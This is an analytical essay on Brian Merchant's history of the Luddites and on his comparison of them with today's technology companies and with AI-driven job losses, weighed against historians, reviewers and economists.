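# Blood in the Machine: Brian Merchant's labor critique of AI and technology companies

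## The Luddite rising as the book tells it

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about AI mainly as a matter of work and power. He was an editor at Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, and wrote *The One Device* (2017), a history of the iPhone. He was the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times from 2023 to early 2024, and later became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. After the newspaper laid him off, he made his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, a full-time job. It carries reporting and essays on AI, technology companies and labor, and comes out about twice a week in free and paid versions. Paid subscriptions fund it. In *How to win followers and influence people (to subscribe to your newsletter)*, a post about its finances, he told paying readers that he would not be writing any of it without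 them. At the end of October 2026, its home page listed over 45,000 subscribers, a figure that does not separate paying and free subscribers.

The newsletter shares its name with Merchant's book, *Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech* (2023). The book is a narrative history of the Luddites, English textile workers who from 1811 broke machines they believed were destroying their trade, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Dave Karpf's *we should all be luddites now* quotes a passage from the book in which Merchant writes that "Luddite" now means someone who opposes technology blindly and is "doomed and at least a little dumb." Merchant thinks this gets the workers wrong. He argues that they had used machinery all their lives and understood it well, and that they fought both employers' use of certain machines and the factory system that came with them.

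### The trades and the wide frame

The rising drew on three trades in three regions. In Nottinghamshire and the neighboring counties, framework knitters (also called stockingers) made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, according to Kevin Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004). In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers made cotton cloth on handlooms. Much of this work took place at home or in small workshops, for merchants who paid by the piece. The law required a seven-year apprenticeship, and knitters called workers hired without one "colts."

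Merchant describes this life warmly. In *Blood in the Machine*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, he described cloth workers who put in about thirty hours a week, took breaks to walk in their gardens and haggled with the merchants who came to buy. The historian Adrian Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, gives a bleaker account of the stocking trade. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent every week, whether or not they had produced any stockings. In the boom years after 1802, outsiders bought frames as an investment and rented them out, which brought in more knitters and helped push pay down. So the stockingers, at least, had lost much of their independence even though they didn't work in factories.

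The Nottinghamshire dispute centered on the wide frame, which was not a major invention. A skilled knitter made a stocking in one piece, shaped on the frame as a tube. The wide frame instead produced a broad flat sheet, which was cut into stocking shapes and sewn up at the back. The seam gave way early, so the stockings wore out sooner, but women and apprentices with little training could do the work, and the hosiers (the merchants who ran the trade) could sell the product cheaply. The cheap stockings hurt knitters by pulling down the rate for good ones and giving the whole trade a bad name with customers. Merchant told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), that the quarrel over the machine was about "the use to which it was being put."

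The evidence supports Merchant on this point. Randall notes that wide frames had made pantaloons and other goods for years without dispute, and that the trouble began when hosiers used them to make stockings. In December 1811 the Nottingham Review reported that the attackers objected to the worthless and deceptive goods made on the frames, not to any new construction in the frames themselves. The knitters also believed that the law supported them. They read a charter from Charles II as allowing only stockings made in one piece and permitting the destruction of frames that produced fraudulent articles.

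The croppers faced a worse threat, because the gig mill raised the nap of the cloth mechanically and the shearing frame cut it, which left them with nothing to do. Binfield points out that the result never matched hand-cropped cloth. Weavers feared the steam-powered loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit. Few power looms were running when the anger began, as Merchant concedes in the 99% Invisible interview, but weavers could see that more were coming.

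### Petitions, war and the first raids

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned unions, so workers had to rely on Parliament and the old statutes on their trades, including a Tudor ban on gig mills. The woollen workers asked Parliament to enforce those statutes, but it held inquiries in 1803 and 1806 and repealed them in 1809. Merchant makes much of this sequence, rightly in the case of Yorkshire, where the croppers had gone through the proper channels and Parliament responded by abolishing the rules they appealed to. The cotton weavers' campaign of petitions and strikes in 1808 also failed. The order was less neat for the stocking knitters. Parliament had rejected their request for regulation in 1778, but their largest petition came in the spring of 1812, after a year of frame-breaking.

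Meanwhile, trade was collapsing. From 1807 Britain blockaded French-controlled ports under decrees known as the Orders in Council. The United States retaliated in 1809 with a law closing its ports to British ships, and both Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool lost an important market. Then the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose. Merchant counts the trade restrictions among the big causes of the rising. He told Bateman that England had imposed the embargo on the United States to punish it for siding with France. In fact the United States had closed its own ports, but Merchant is right about the effect on employment.

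In their first action, early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of wide frames, which stopped the machines without ruining them. The hosiers would not give way. On 11 March knitters from the villages marched into Nottingham to present their case, the magistrates called out troops, and the marchers left quietly. Later that day a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. After two more weeks of attacks, the hosiers attended a public meeting, where they condemned the violence and, in the same resolutions, recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held through the summer.

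In the autumn of 1811, hosiers began to get letters signed by Ned Ludd. In the stories, Ludd was a stocking-frame apprentice who had once smashed his machine with a hammer. On the night of 10 November, a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, and the defenders shot one of them dead. The others regrouped, forced their way in and smashed all the wide frames but spared the standard ones. They also wrecked the furniture in revenge. By the end of January 1812, the Nottingham Journal reported, attackers had destroyed nearly a hundred frames in seven days. The town offered £2,000 in rewards for information, without success.

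Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. On 14 February the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make it a hanging offense. Lord Byron opposed it on 27 February, in his first speech in the House of Lords, and asked, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" The bill became law on 20 March. Randall judges that it failed as a tool for prosecutors. Nottingham's town clerk had warned the government that his informants would stop talking once their evidence could hang a man, and at the March assizes the court had to use the older Act, transporting five people under it. But the threat of hanging, together with more soldiers, did quiet the county.

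### Rawfolds, Horsfall and York

By then the croppers had begun breaking machines. On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces broke the shearing frames in a workshop at Marsh, near Huddersfield, then did the same at Crosland Moor. The leader called the roll by number before they marched off. Within two months most of the small masters in the district had lost their machines or taken them down. That left the large mills, whose owners had the money to defend themselves. On 9 April a crowd estimated at three hundred got into a large mill near Wakefield and did £700 worth of damage.

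Three days later they attacked Rawfolds, William Cartwright's mill. In Merchant's telling, this is the climax of the rising, and George Mellor, a young cropper just out of his apprenticeship, leads more than a hundred men. Cartwright had blocked his windows with flagstones and had soldiers sleeping inside. The attackers went at the doors with sledgehammers and then axes under steady fire, and had almost broken through when they gave up. They left two dying men behind, John Booth and Samuel Hartley. Mellor had talked Booth, a saddler's apprentice, into joining, and in Merchant's account Booth's death pushes Mellor toward murder. Randall takes the deaths as a sign that support reached beyond the threatened trade, since neither man worked in wool.

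The shootings that followed also had a more calculated reason. So long as the big mills ran shearing frames, the small masters would have to buy theirs back or go out of business, and the big mills were now too strong to attack. On 18 April someone shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. In the last days of April gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. Horsfall had mounted cannon at his mill and had allegedly promised to ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. Merchant says the Luddites lost public sympathy because of the murder. That may have been true among the better-off, but on 9 May the Leeds Mercury still believed that the "lower classes" looked on the machine-breakers with something like approval.

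In Lancashire and Cheshire the rising was brief, drew large crowds and overlapped with food riots. On 14 April a crowd of about 3,000 destroyed the looms in a Stockport mill in daylight. A few days later, defenders at a mill in Middleton shot five people dead. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

In January 1813, a special court at York sent Mellor and two others to the gallows for Horsfall's murder on the word of an accomplice. More executions followed for the raids. Not all the men on trial for machine-breaking were executed, though Merchant told 99% Invisible that they "were all put to death as well." The Crown had charged more than sixty people, and about thirty of them went free.

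*Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Jeff Horn, 2005) gives the most useful figures for the scale of the rising. In the Midlands, the Luddites carried out at least a hundred attacks in the first wave and broke about 1,000 of 25,000 stocking frames. Damage across all three regions came to perhaps £100,000. Later outbreaks, up to early 1817, added a few hundred frames. Merchant's "thousands" of smashed machines is at the high end of what these figures support, unless the Luddites also broke a great many shearing frames and looms. The courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. The Luddites and the farm rioters of the early 1830s together killed two people.

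The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. That comparison appears in nearly every account, and it holds for the regular army. Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 when local militia are included.

### What the workers asked for

The demands are important to Merchant because they show that the workers had a program. He told Bateman that workers asked Parliament for a minimum wage and a ban on "truck," or paying wages in goods. They also wanted it to enforce the existing rules on apprenticeship and quality. Merchant describes written proposals for a tax on the extra length of cloth a machine could produce, which he likens to a value-added tax. Part of the revenue would support workers. The workers also proposed that their employers bring the machines in gradually.

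In 1812 Gravener Henson led the knitters' campaign for a law against frauds and abuses in the stocking trade, and within days he collected over 10,000 signatures for a petition. After a parliamentary committee heard the case, members stripped the bill of most of its content. The Lords rejected what remained in July, and Lord Sidmouth said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle before them again. Henson blamed "Dr Smith's Disciples," meaning the followers of Adam Smith and the free market.

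All this supports the first half of Merchant's thesis, that the Luddites did not oppose technology as such. They picked their targets, offered terms, and in Nottinghamshire stopped when they got them. The claim fits the croppers less well. Knitters could accept a wide frame that made pantaloons, but croppers could hardly accept a shearing frame on any terms unless someone found them other work, and Randall describes the Yorkshire conflict as much more directly one of man against machine. The second half of the thesis, about factories, fits the north better than Nottinghamshire. Merchant quotes the workers' dread of having to "stand at their command," but only in the north were the machines in mills. Nottinghamshire's frames were in cottages and small shops, and the fight there was over prices, rents and quality.

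### Hobsbawm, Thompson and the historians' quarrel

Much of Merchant's reading goes back to two Marxist historians. In *The machine breakers*, Eric Hobsbawm (1952) set out to show that machine-breaking was a sensible tactic, and coined the phrase "collective bargaining by riot" to describe it. He argued that because knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, an employer could always find someone hungry enough to keep working. Breaking a frame stopped production on it even if someone was willing to work. It also hurt the hosier directly, since he often owned the frame and collected rent on it. British workers had wrecked property in this way for over a century, sometimes successfully. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable raise.

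Hobsbawm also recognized a second kind of wrecking, aimed at new labor-saving machines, but he thought it was weaker and more selective than legend suggests. Lancashire crowds in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies of up to twenty-four spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. This example is very close to Merchant's thesis. But Merchant reads more into the workers' choice of targets than Hobsbawm, who cautioned against reading too much into it because they were still far from understanding the economic system they were about to face.

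Merchant takes his broader historical interpretation from E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Thompson wanted to rescue the Luddites and others like them from what he called "the enormous condescension of posterity," a phrase New Books Network uses to describe Merchant's own project. Thompson placed the rising at the time when the state was scrapping its old protections for workers and imposing free markets against their will, and he saw it as a step toward a working class conscious of itself. Merchant repeats that last claim to Bateman and adds that some former Luddites later helped overturn the ban on unions.

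Thompson went further and called Luddism a "quasi-insurrectionary movement," always close to revolution. Randall describes how other historians disagree about this. Malcolm Thomis (1970) found no real link to radical politics and saw only people who broke machines as a deliberate policy. J. R. Dinwiddy (1979) found that trade grievances and radical politics did mix in the later stages in Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire, but found no sign of this in the Midlands. Craig Calhoun (1982) accepted that the Luddites were hostile to the state, but judged their hostility backward-looking, with little in common with the reformers of the day. Randall prefers not to choose between these views and treats the rising as a mixture of industrial, radical and revolutionary protest, in proportions that varied by place and month.

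The book tells the Luddite rising as one story, though it may not have been one movement. Hobsbawm thought that the authorities had lumped several distinct kinds of machine-breaking together for administrative convenience. Merchant answers that Luddism was a decentralized set of cells that copied one another's success, and he compares it to Occupy Wall Street. The cells probably had somewhat more contact than that implies, since credible reports describe delegates from the Midlands visiting workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire early in 1812. Still, a shared name and some visits do not establish a shared aim. In Nottinghamshire, Ned Ludd wrote of common interests with the "Gentlemen Hosiers," while in Yorkshire he mostly issued threats.

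The way the rising ended is also a reason not to overstate machinery's role in it. Merchant attributes the end to military defeat and lost sympathy. Binfield agrees that the soldiers and spies mattered, but he also credits the government's withdrawal of the Orders in Council, somewhat lower food prices, and some employers' concessions on wages and the use of machines. He concludes that machinery alone was not the main source of the anger.

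## The comparison with today's technology companies

Merchant wrote his history of the 1810s with Silicon Valley in mind, and he keeps returning to Uber and Amazon. Uber is the clearer example. The comparison is about how a business breaks into a regulated trade, not about any similarity between a ride-hailing app and a stocking frame.

The comparison starts with capital. Factory owners who could raise money built on a scale that a weaver working at home could not match, and they drove a town's craftsmen out of business. Uber had venture capital, money from investors who buy stakes in young companies and can wait years for a return. In his interview with Bateman, Merchant says this allowed Uber to go ten years without having to make a profit.

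Merchant also says the early industrialists ignored the statutes on apprenticeship and quality. Taxi drivers, too, worked under a city code, and in New York a cab's owner had to buy a permit called a medallion. Uber said these rules didn't apply to it because it was not a taxi company. Merchant told Bateman that a critic would call this the company's real innovation, more than using GPS to match riders with drivers. He calls it arbitrage, because Uber profited from the difference between the rules its rivals obeyed and the ones it obeyed itself. In both periods, companies used novelty as an excuse. Factory owners told Parliament, in Merchant's paraphrase, that the technology was new and times were changing.

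Then the newcomer undercuts the firms that still follow the rules and raises its prices once they are gone. Merchant says Uber used its investors' money to do this.

The steps about law and novelty fit both periods well, but the last one has no real counterpart in textiles. Uber may have used investors' money to buy its market, but hosiers who sold cheap stockings were not taking losses to corner theirs, and competition among the cotton mills kept pushing the price of cloth down for decades.

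Merchant considers Richard Arkwright, whose cotton-spinning mills other owners copied, a better precursor to the app companies. In Rushkoff's *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?*, an interview, Merchant says Arkwright grew rich because he was willing to "corrode norms and standards," not because he was a brilliant inventor. Cabinets of Wisdom's *Blood in the Machine by Brian Merchant*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, describes the discipline in Arkwright's mills. He ran two overlapping thirteen-hour shifts. A bell rang at five, the gates shut, and anyone who came late lost the day's pay. Employers of the time presented this as flexibility, since workers no longer had to give notice before staying away. Merchant sees the same reasoning in companies that tell drivers they can log on whenever they like.

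### Gig work, Amazon and the conditions for revolt

Merchant thinks the workers who most resemble the Luddites today are gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, usually as contractors without benefits. *A new tech rebellion is taking shape*, an excerpt from the book, describes New York taxi drivers who once earned more and now compete for each fare under an algorithm they cannot inspect. Uber and Lyft can change rates whenever they want. Proposition 22, a California ballot measure, keeps drivers from becoming employees or forming a union, and Merchant compares it to the laws that stopped weavers from organizing.

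He also compares workers' chances of advancement. A journeyman weaver could hope to become a master, and a cab driver could save up for a medallion. A driver for Uber or Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, may get a better rating but has no higher job to move into. Chris Smalls, who led the first successful union drive at an Amazon warehouse, had applied for promotion dozens of times in five years, and Amazon turned him down every time.

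The comparison is looser for Amazon. Its warehouse workers work at a fixed pace under constant supervision, as factory workers did in the 1810s, but they did not lose a craft to Amazon the way croppers lost theirs to the shearing frame. They are therefore closer to the workers in Arkwright's mills than to the people who attacked machines.

Merchant concludes that workers revolt under certain conditions. Employers use technology to replace skilled work or get around regulations, especially in hard times. Customs that people relied on break down, the owners look greedy, and workers lose their routes to a better position. Above all, workers have no say in how the technology is introduced and no legal way to bargain over it. He concedes one large difference, which is that George Mellor could see Horsfall's mill on the edge of Huddersfield, whereas today's worker may be up against lines of code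 or a plant on another continent. Merchant thinks this is one reason anger at employers has been so diffuse in recent decades.

### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

Few reviewers dispute Merchant's account of the Luddites. Karpf says specialists would find it uncontroversial, and that Merchant's contribution is to use it to challenge the usual story of technological progress. Reviewers disagree over what the history can prove about the present.

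In *If only the Luddites had Won* (2024), a review for the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, Robert Knox says that the similarities are worth pursuing but that the connection is "more analogous than causal." That is a fair complaint about the book's subtitle, which refers to the *origins* of a rebellion against Big Tech, since Uber drivers did not get their grievances from the croppers. Merchant argues that the same conflict keeps recurring because little has changed since 1811 in how economies are organized or how employers introduce machines. To show a recurring pattern, though, he would also have to account for the many times when workers took up new machinery without resisting.

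Merchant's vocabulary makes the two periods look more alike than they were. Gavin Mueller, a scholar of digital culture who has also written a book on the Luddites, reviewed Merchant's for the New York Times, and Business Standard reprinted the review as *The Luddites of Big Tech* (2023). He notes that Merchant calls factory owners "tech titans" who are "disrupting" textiles, and uses the word "automation," which dates from the 1940s. Mueller doesn't mind this, observing that writers have always used the Luddites to talk about their own time. Thompson brought them into the 1960s debates about political consciousness, and Kirkpatrick Sale used them for environmental politics in the 1990s. But after 350 pages of this vocabulary, a reader will find the modern parallel persuasive before Merchant has argued for it.

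The blog LibrarianShipwreck asks what "Luddism" can mean outside its own time. Karpf defines a Luddite broadly, as anyone who thinks about power and insists on asking who will get the gains from technology. His modern examples are Smalls and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry. This definition usefully separates the word from Sale's hostility to technology as such, but it also covers nearly every trade unionist and many economists. Patrick McGinty, in the Cleveland Review of Books' *A Real and Un-Automated Horse*, keeps closer to the history by insisting that the Luddites were a group. He points out that people now use the word for a lone eccentric, which makes a widely shared complaint look like a personal quirk.

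McGinty's own example is the protesters in San Francisco who stopped driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the hoods, which confused the sensors. Merchant's book persuaded him to stop arguing about sensors and say instead that he doesn't trust the companies. He acknowledges that the technology can be at fault too. When California suspended the permit of Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, the immediate reason was that one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian twenty feet. Cruise's executives were also at fault, because they first showed regulators a shortened video.

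The reviewers split along political lines over what workers should do now. Mueller thinks Merchant is too mild. The gig workers in the book want regulation and fair treatment and never turn to sabotage, and Mueller doubts that laws will be enough: "It might require a few hammers." In the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*, Robert Bellafiore rejects any new uprising and calls the Luddites an odd model because they lost. But he agrees with Merchant that the stocking frame itself did not determine the outcome. The state chose a side and sent troops, he writes, so nobody can say that technology simply took its natural course. A socialist critic, Mark Allison (2024), asks in *The Attenuated Politics of Popular Luddism* whether anyone could carry out the book's lessons under capitalism.

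Bellafiore's concession matters most for the comparison because it is the part of Merchant's case that people who dislike his politics can still accept. It does not settle whether the state chose badly, and critics who raise either of the two main objections to Merchant hold that the state did not.

### Cheap cloth and cheap rides

Merchant describes a struggle between workers and owners. Bateman suggested to him that it might also be one between workers and consumers, and gave translation as an example. Bateman has worked with professional interpreters and admires them, but they are expensive and hard to schedule, and they tire so quickly that a long meeting needs two. He would be delighted to have a good translation device.

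In reply, Merchant distinguished between new markets and existing ones. In Japan he had used a phone to translate the buttons on a ramen ordering machine. He thinks such uses are great because tourists never hired interpreters for that, so the software took nobody's work. He sees a problem when a translation company can use the same tool to cut costs at its workers' expense. He called getting the benefit without the harm the "million dollar question" and admitted he had no answer. He added that investors' money distorts the market, because a company that can lose billions is not offering its customers an honest price.

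The point about investors' money weakens the consumer's case for Uber. If fares are low only until the taxis are gone, passengers gain for a few years and then lose. But Bateman also observed that many people prefer Uber to taxis, and they could still prefer it after fares rise. The point does not apply to cotton, which stayed cheap.

Bateman's next example was a cooperative grocery in his neighborhood, owned by the people who shop there. It pays a living wage, and in three years he has not noticed a single employee leave. He loves it, but he increasingly shops at a fluorescent-lit supermarket with badly paid staff because the cooperative is so expensive. He asked whether an economy full of such cooperatives would be better. Merchant called the store an extreme case that serves a niche, and said that people are already awash in "cheap crap" and might be glad of less.

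That answer works for someone who can afford fewer and better things. It does little for a laborer in 1812 who needed stockings and could afford only bad ones, and most buyers of cheap cloth were workers themselves. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, gives Merchant a stronger reply in a review on Resilience. He says the old trade laws also protected customers, because someone who knew cloth inspected it for buyers who could not spot inferior goods themselves. This fits the stocking trade, where the knitters were partly complaining about fraud. But Doctorow's argument justifies inspecting and labeling stockings, not banning the sale of cheap ones to people who know what they are buying.

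### Wages in the early nineteenth century

Merchant's critics also argue that even if machinery hurt the weavers, it made their descendants far richer, and that a Luddite victory would have kept everyone poor.

According to a figure from the book that McGinty quotes, a Lancashire weaver's weekly wage fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 shillings in 1811. Food was expensive by then, so the real loss was even greater. But so few steam looms were running that machines can hardly have caused most of the fall. Lost export markets and a surplus of weavers are more likely causes.

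The best-known study of the economy as a whole is *Engels' Pause* (2009) by the economic historian Robert Allen. It compares output per worker in Britain with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent, while the rate of profit doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Other historians have disputed the price index behind these figures, and Gregory Clark's wage series shows larger gains in the early decades.

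If Allen is right, the wage stagnation before 1840 supports Merchant. A cropper who marched on Rawfolds at twenty-two would have been fifty before wages began to keep pace with output, and gains for later generations would not have fed him in the meantime. The growth after 1840 supports Merchant's critics, because ordinary workers shared in it and their wages eventually rose faster than output per worker.

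Allen's explanation also creates a difficulty for Merchant. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital and therefore profits. Owners saved those profits and invested them in more machinery, so the inequality helped pay for the growth. A tax on machine-made cloth in 1812 would have paid to feed unemployed croppers, but it might also have slowed the investment that raised wages after 1840. Nobody knows by how much, though a small tax probably would not have stopped that investment.

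The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give Merchant more support in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the Luddites' day, at first believed that machinery would help workers but later changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry was probably the reason. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. They argue that automation raises pay only when it also creates new tasks for people or enough jobs in related trades, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot press for a share of the gains.

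Their emphasis on bargaining power is very close to Merchant's. The other conditions are further from his argument, since a union can demand a share of the gains but can't create new industries by itself. Together, the two studies support his account of who suffered from industrialization and for how long, but they don't show that Britain could have had the later growth if it had met the Luddites' demands.

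### Machinery under workers' control

Merchant told Bateman that workers might have brought the new machines into their existing workshops and run them under their own control. He conceded that output would perhaps have been lower, but said it would have been high enough to satisfy demand, at least if Britain had not been fighting for export markets. He recommends *The Future Encyclopedia of Luddism*, an essay by the law professor Miriam Cherry that imagines a world where the Luddites won. By Merchant's description, technology there keeps developing, but workers' collectives and cooperatives own much of the industry, and the gap between owners and workers is smaller. The essay is speculative fiction, so it can make this alternative easier to imagine but is not evidence that the alternative would have worked.

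The Nottinghamshire knitters made the one real attempt to run machines on workers' terms. The extracts in Cabinets of Wisdom describe what Gravener Henson did in 1812, after turning from petitions to organizing. His society was a federation of local groups with thirty to a hundred members each, and lawyers checked its rules against the ban on unions. It rented idle stocking frames and let them out to its members, so that hosiers had to offer decent pay or lose their knitters. A member who disliked his job could draw a weekly allowance until he found a better one. The society planned to sell its stockings directly to London. However, the knitters were using the old frames and did not have to find work for people whom a new machine had displaced.

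When Bateman asked for later successes, Merchant admitted that industrial history "kind of goes one way." He mentioned the American car plants of sixty or seventy years ago, where automation went together with pensions and wages that could buy a house. Those workers had strong unions, but the companies still owned the machines and decided what to make. So his best example shows workers bargaining for a share of the proceeds, a more modest goal than control and one with a far better record.

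Worker control would also leave Bateman's question about consumers unanswered. A knitters' cooperative wants a high price for stockings, just as a hosier does. It may also want to keep out newcomers, such as the women and apprentices who worked the wide frames. Merchant says the test is whether workers have a democratic say over technology. He writes less about how customers, or people who want to enter the trade, would have a say.

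### The people who now call themselves Luddites

In September 2025 Merchant announced in his newsletter that "the Luddite Renaissance is in full swing." Six days later, a mostly young crowd marched through Manhattan and demonstrated outside the Tesla and Apple stores, according to the blog post *Luddite protest in New York* (2025). One marcher, Logan Lane, said the Luddite Club had chapters in some 25 communities and campuses. At a rally on the High Line, a New York park, people in gnome hats chanted about freeing "the iPad babies." Briefly's *I went to an anti-tech rally, where Gen Z smashed iPhones* reports that a note inside each hat criticized AI data centers, among other things, and invited people to join the renaissance.

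These groups have adopted the Luddite name more readily than Merchant's definition of it. Much of their complaint is about phones and attention, and their members are often students who do not yet have a trade to lose. A teenager who gives up a smartphone is not obviously a Luddite under the strict reading in Merchant's book, which treats Luddism as a fight over work.

The opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI services, is larger and has had more effect. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reported that New York moved closer in June 2026 to a legal pause on building new ones. By September, Ari Weitzman (2026) described states pausing construction as a national trend in *The data center boom and backlash*. Merchant, in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026), cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which 75 percent of Americans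 said they would oppose a data center where they live. He sees a sustained rage at the industry's main aims. But the poll asked about people's own neighborhoods, and someone can object to a huge building next door without having any view on who controls machinery at work. In *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?*, Nick Heer (2026) contrasts Merchant with Andrew Sharp, who doubts that the mood will last, because movements driven by social media often fade as fast as they grew.

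Data centers give opponents the visible target that Merchant had found missing in 2023, which makes his views on sabotage relevant to the present. He ended the excerpt from his book by imagining that workers "might just reach, once again, for their hammers," which can be read as a warning or a hope. He is more direct elsewhere in the book, where he lists solidarity and "unrepentantly aggressive actions" against particular technologies among the things that worked for the Luddites. He lists violence against people and the lack of a political body to work with among the things that failed. In August 2026 he reported that a grand jury had refused to indict a man caught on camera destroying surveillance equipment made by the company Flock, and he took it as a sign of how far public feeling had moved. The jury's sympathy protects the man from prison but puts much less pressure on Flock than a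 broken frame put on a Nottingham hosier.

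## AI at work: layoffs, testimonies and a union contract

In the spring of 2025 Merchant wrote about two companies where, he argued, people were already losing work to AI. One was Duolingo, the maker of a language-learning app. In April its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, sent staff a memo declaring the company "AI-first." *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, judge employees partly on their skill with AI, and let a team hire only if it could not automate more of its work.

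This was not new to Duolingo's contractors. The Washington Post reported in *Some Duolingo Workers Were Fired in Favor of AI* (2024) that the company had cut lesson writers and translators in several waves during 2023, and a spokesman confirmed that it let go about 10 percent of its contractors at the end of that year. Merchant reported another round of cuts in October 2024.

Von Ahn replied that Duolingo had "never laid off any full-time employees" and didn't plan to, and that the number of contractors had always risen and fallen with the company's needs (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'*). Neither statement contradicts anything Merchant wrote, since his complaint was about the people Duolingo could drop without a layoff. The spokesman also told the Washington Post that the company had tried to find another role for every contractor.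 Benjamin Costello, a Russian-language translator whom Duolingo let go in August 2023, said nobody had offered him one.

Business Insider, a news site, is a weaker example. In May 2025 its chief executive, Barbara Peng, announced in one memo that it was cutting 21 percent of its staff and going "all-in on AI." *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff* (Roush, 2025) reprints the full memo, in which Peng gave a different reason for the cuts. About 70 percent of the business depended to some degree on web traffic, and she wanted the company to be small enough to survive a sudden drop. She was also closing most of its shopping coverage, which relied on search engines. She discussed AI last, as a separate change. AI may have contributed indirectly, because people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to visit a news site, and Peng did mention a major shift in how people find information.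 But she did not claim that software would do the work of the people she was dismissing.

Some companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. This practice, called AI washing, makes it hard to tell from a company's announcement whether AI caused the layoffs. Merchant acknowledges the practice and treats it as one more thing managers can do with AI. He told Bateman that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks many companies do it. Merchant's account of how managers behave is reasonable, but AI washing counts against the claim that AI is taking jobs. A worker whom the company would have dismissed anyway did not lose the job to AI, and a rule about AI would not have saved it.

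### An apocalypse or a crisis

In a newsletter post, *The AI jobs crisis is here, now* (2025), Merchant used Duolingo to contrast the AI jobs apocalypse, the forecast that AI will soon take over a large share of all jobs, with what he thinks is happening instead. He argues that managers are choosing to use AI to cut labor costs and gain control over workers, and he calls this the AI jobs crisis. He sees it in the falling income of freelance writers and illustrators and in companies quietly hiring fewer people, so layoff counts would miss much of it.

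Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made the best-known forecast of mass job losses that same month. He told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that the companies building it owed people an honest warning. Merchant replied that such forecasts make job losses sound like a natural disaster, when particular executives decide on them, and help sell AI to those executives.

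Merchant still held this view in September 2026. After three years of predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that it had arrived, "kind of," but that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. He drew partly on a report by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, which showed workers growing more negative about AI.

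That is a fair description of 2026, but it doesn't refute Amodei, whose five-year forecast runs to 2030. Both accounts could also be true. If ten thousand managers each decide to stop hiring junior staff, half of entry-level jobs could disappear, and each loss would still be someone's decision. The two men mainly disagree about how much choice the managers have. Merchant thinks they could be made to decide otherwise. But if competitors who automate can charge half as much, a manager who refuses may lose the business.

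### "AI Killed My Job"

Most of Merchant's own evidence comes from "AI Killed My Job," a series in his newsletter. It began in 2025 with an open call for workers to describe what AI had done to their jobs, and hundreds replied. Merchant published a selection of the accounts by trade, usually without names. The series included fifteen accounts from tech workers and twelve from copywriters, as well as installments on translators and visual artists.

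"Killed" covers more than dismissal. Some contributors lost a job, some lost clients one at a time, and others still have the job but no longer like it. Merchant told Bateman that many programmers had taken pride in what they built and now supervise a machine's output, often because an executive ordered everyone to use AI for no clear reason. He attributed those orders to a fear of missing out among finance chiefs and managers, and thought the enthusiasm might be fading as the bills for AI came in.

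The illustrators' accounts help explain why the damage is easy to miss. The public sees their magazine and book covers, but covers often don't pay enough to live on, so many illustrators also draw for advertising agencies or make pictures for companies' internal presentations. Nobody outside the company will complain if an internal picture is only 60 or 70 percent as good as an illustrator's. Merchant says illustrators and copywriters report their biggest losses in this kind of work.

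The usual pattern in translation is deskilling, or reorganizing work so that it needs less skill and the employer can pay less for it. A client who used to send a translator the original text now runs it through software first and sends the output for correction. The client then argues that correcting is easier than translating, and lowers the rate. Merchant says managers may then conclude that they don't need a skilled translator at all.

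Duolingo's contractors went through most of this process. They had been writing lessons and working out the correct ways a learner might translate a phrase. In June 2023 the company said it had begun using AI to write sentences for its lessons. Managers told contractors that their work might shrink, but didn't say exactly why. One of the remaining contractors told the Washington Post that by January 2024 they were reviewing AI-produced text that fell short of Duolingo's standard. The worker expected the reviewing work to disappear too if the software improved.

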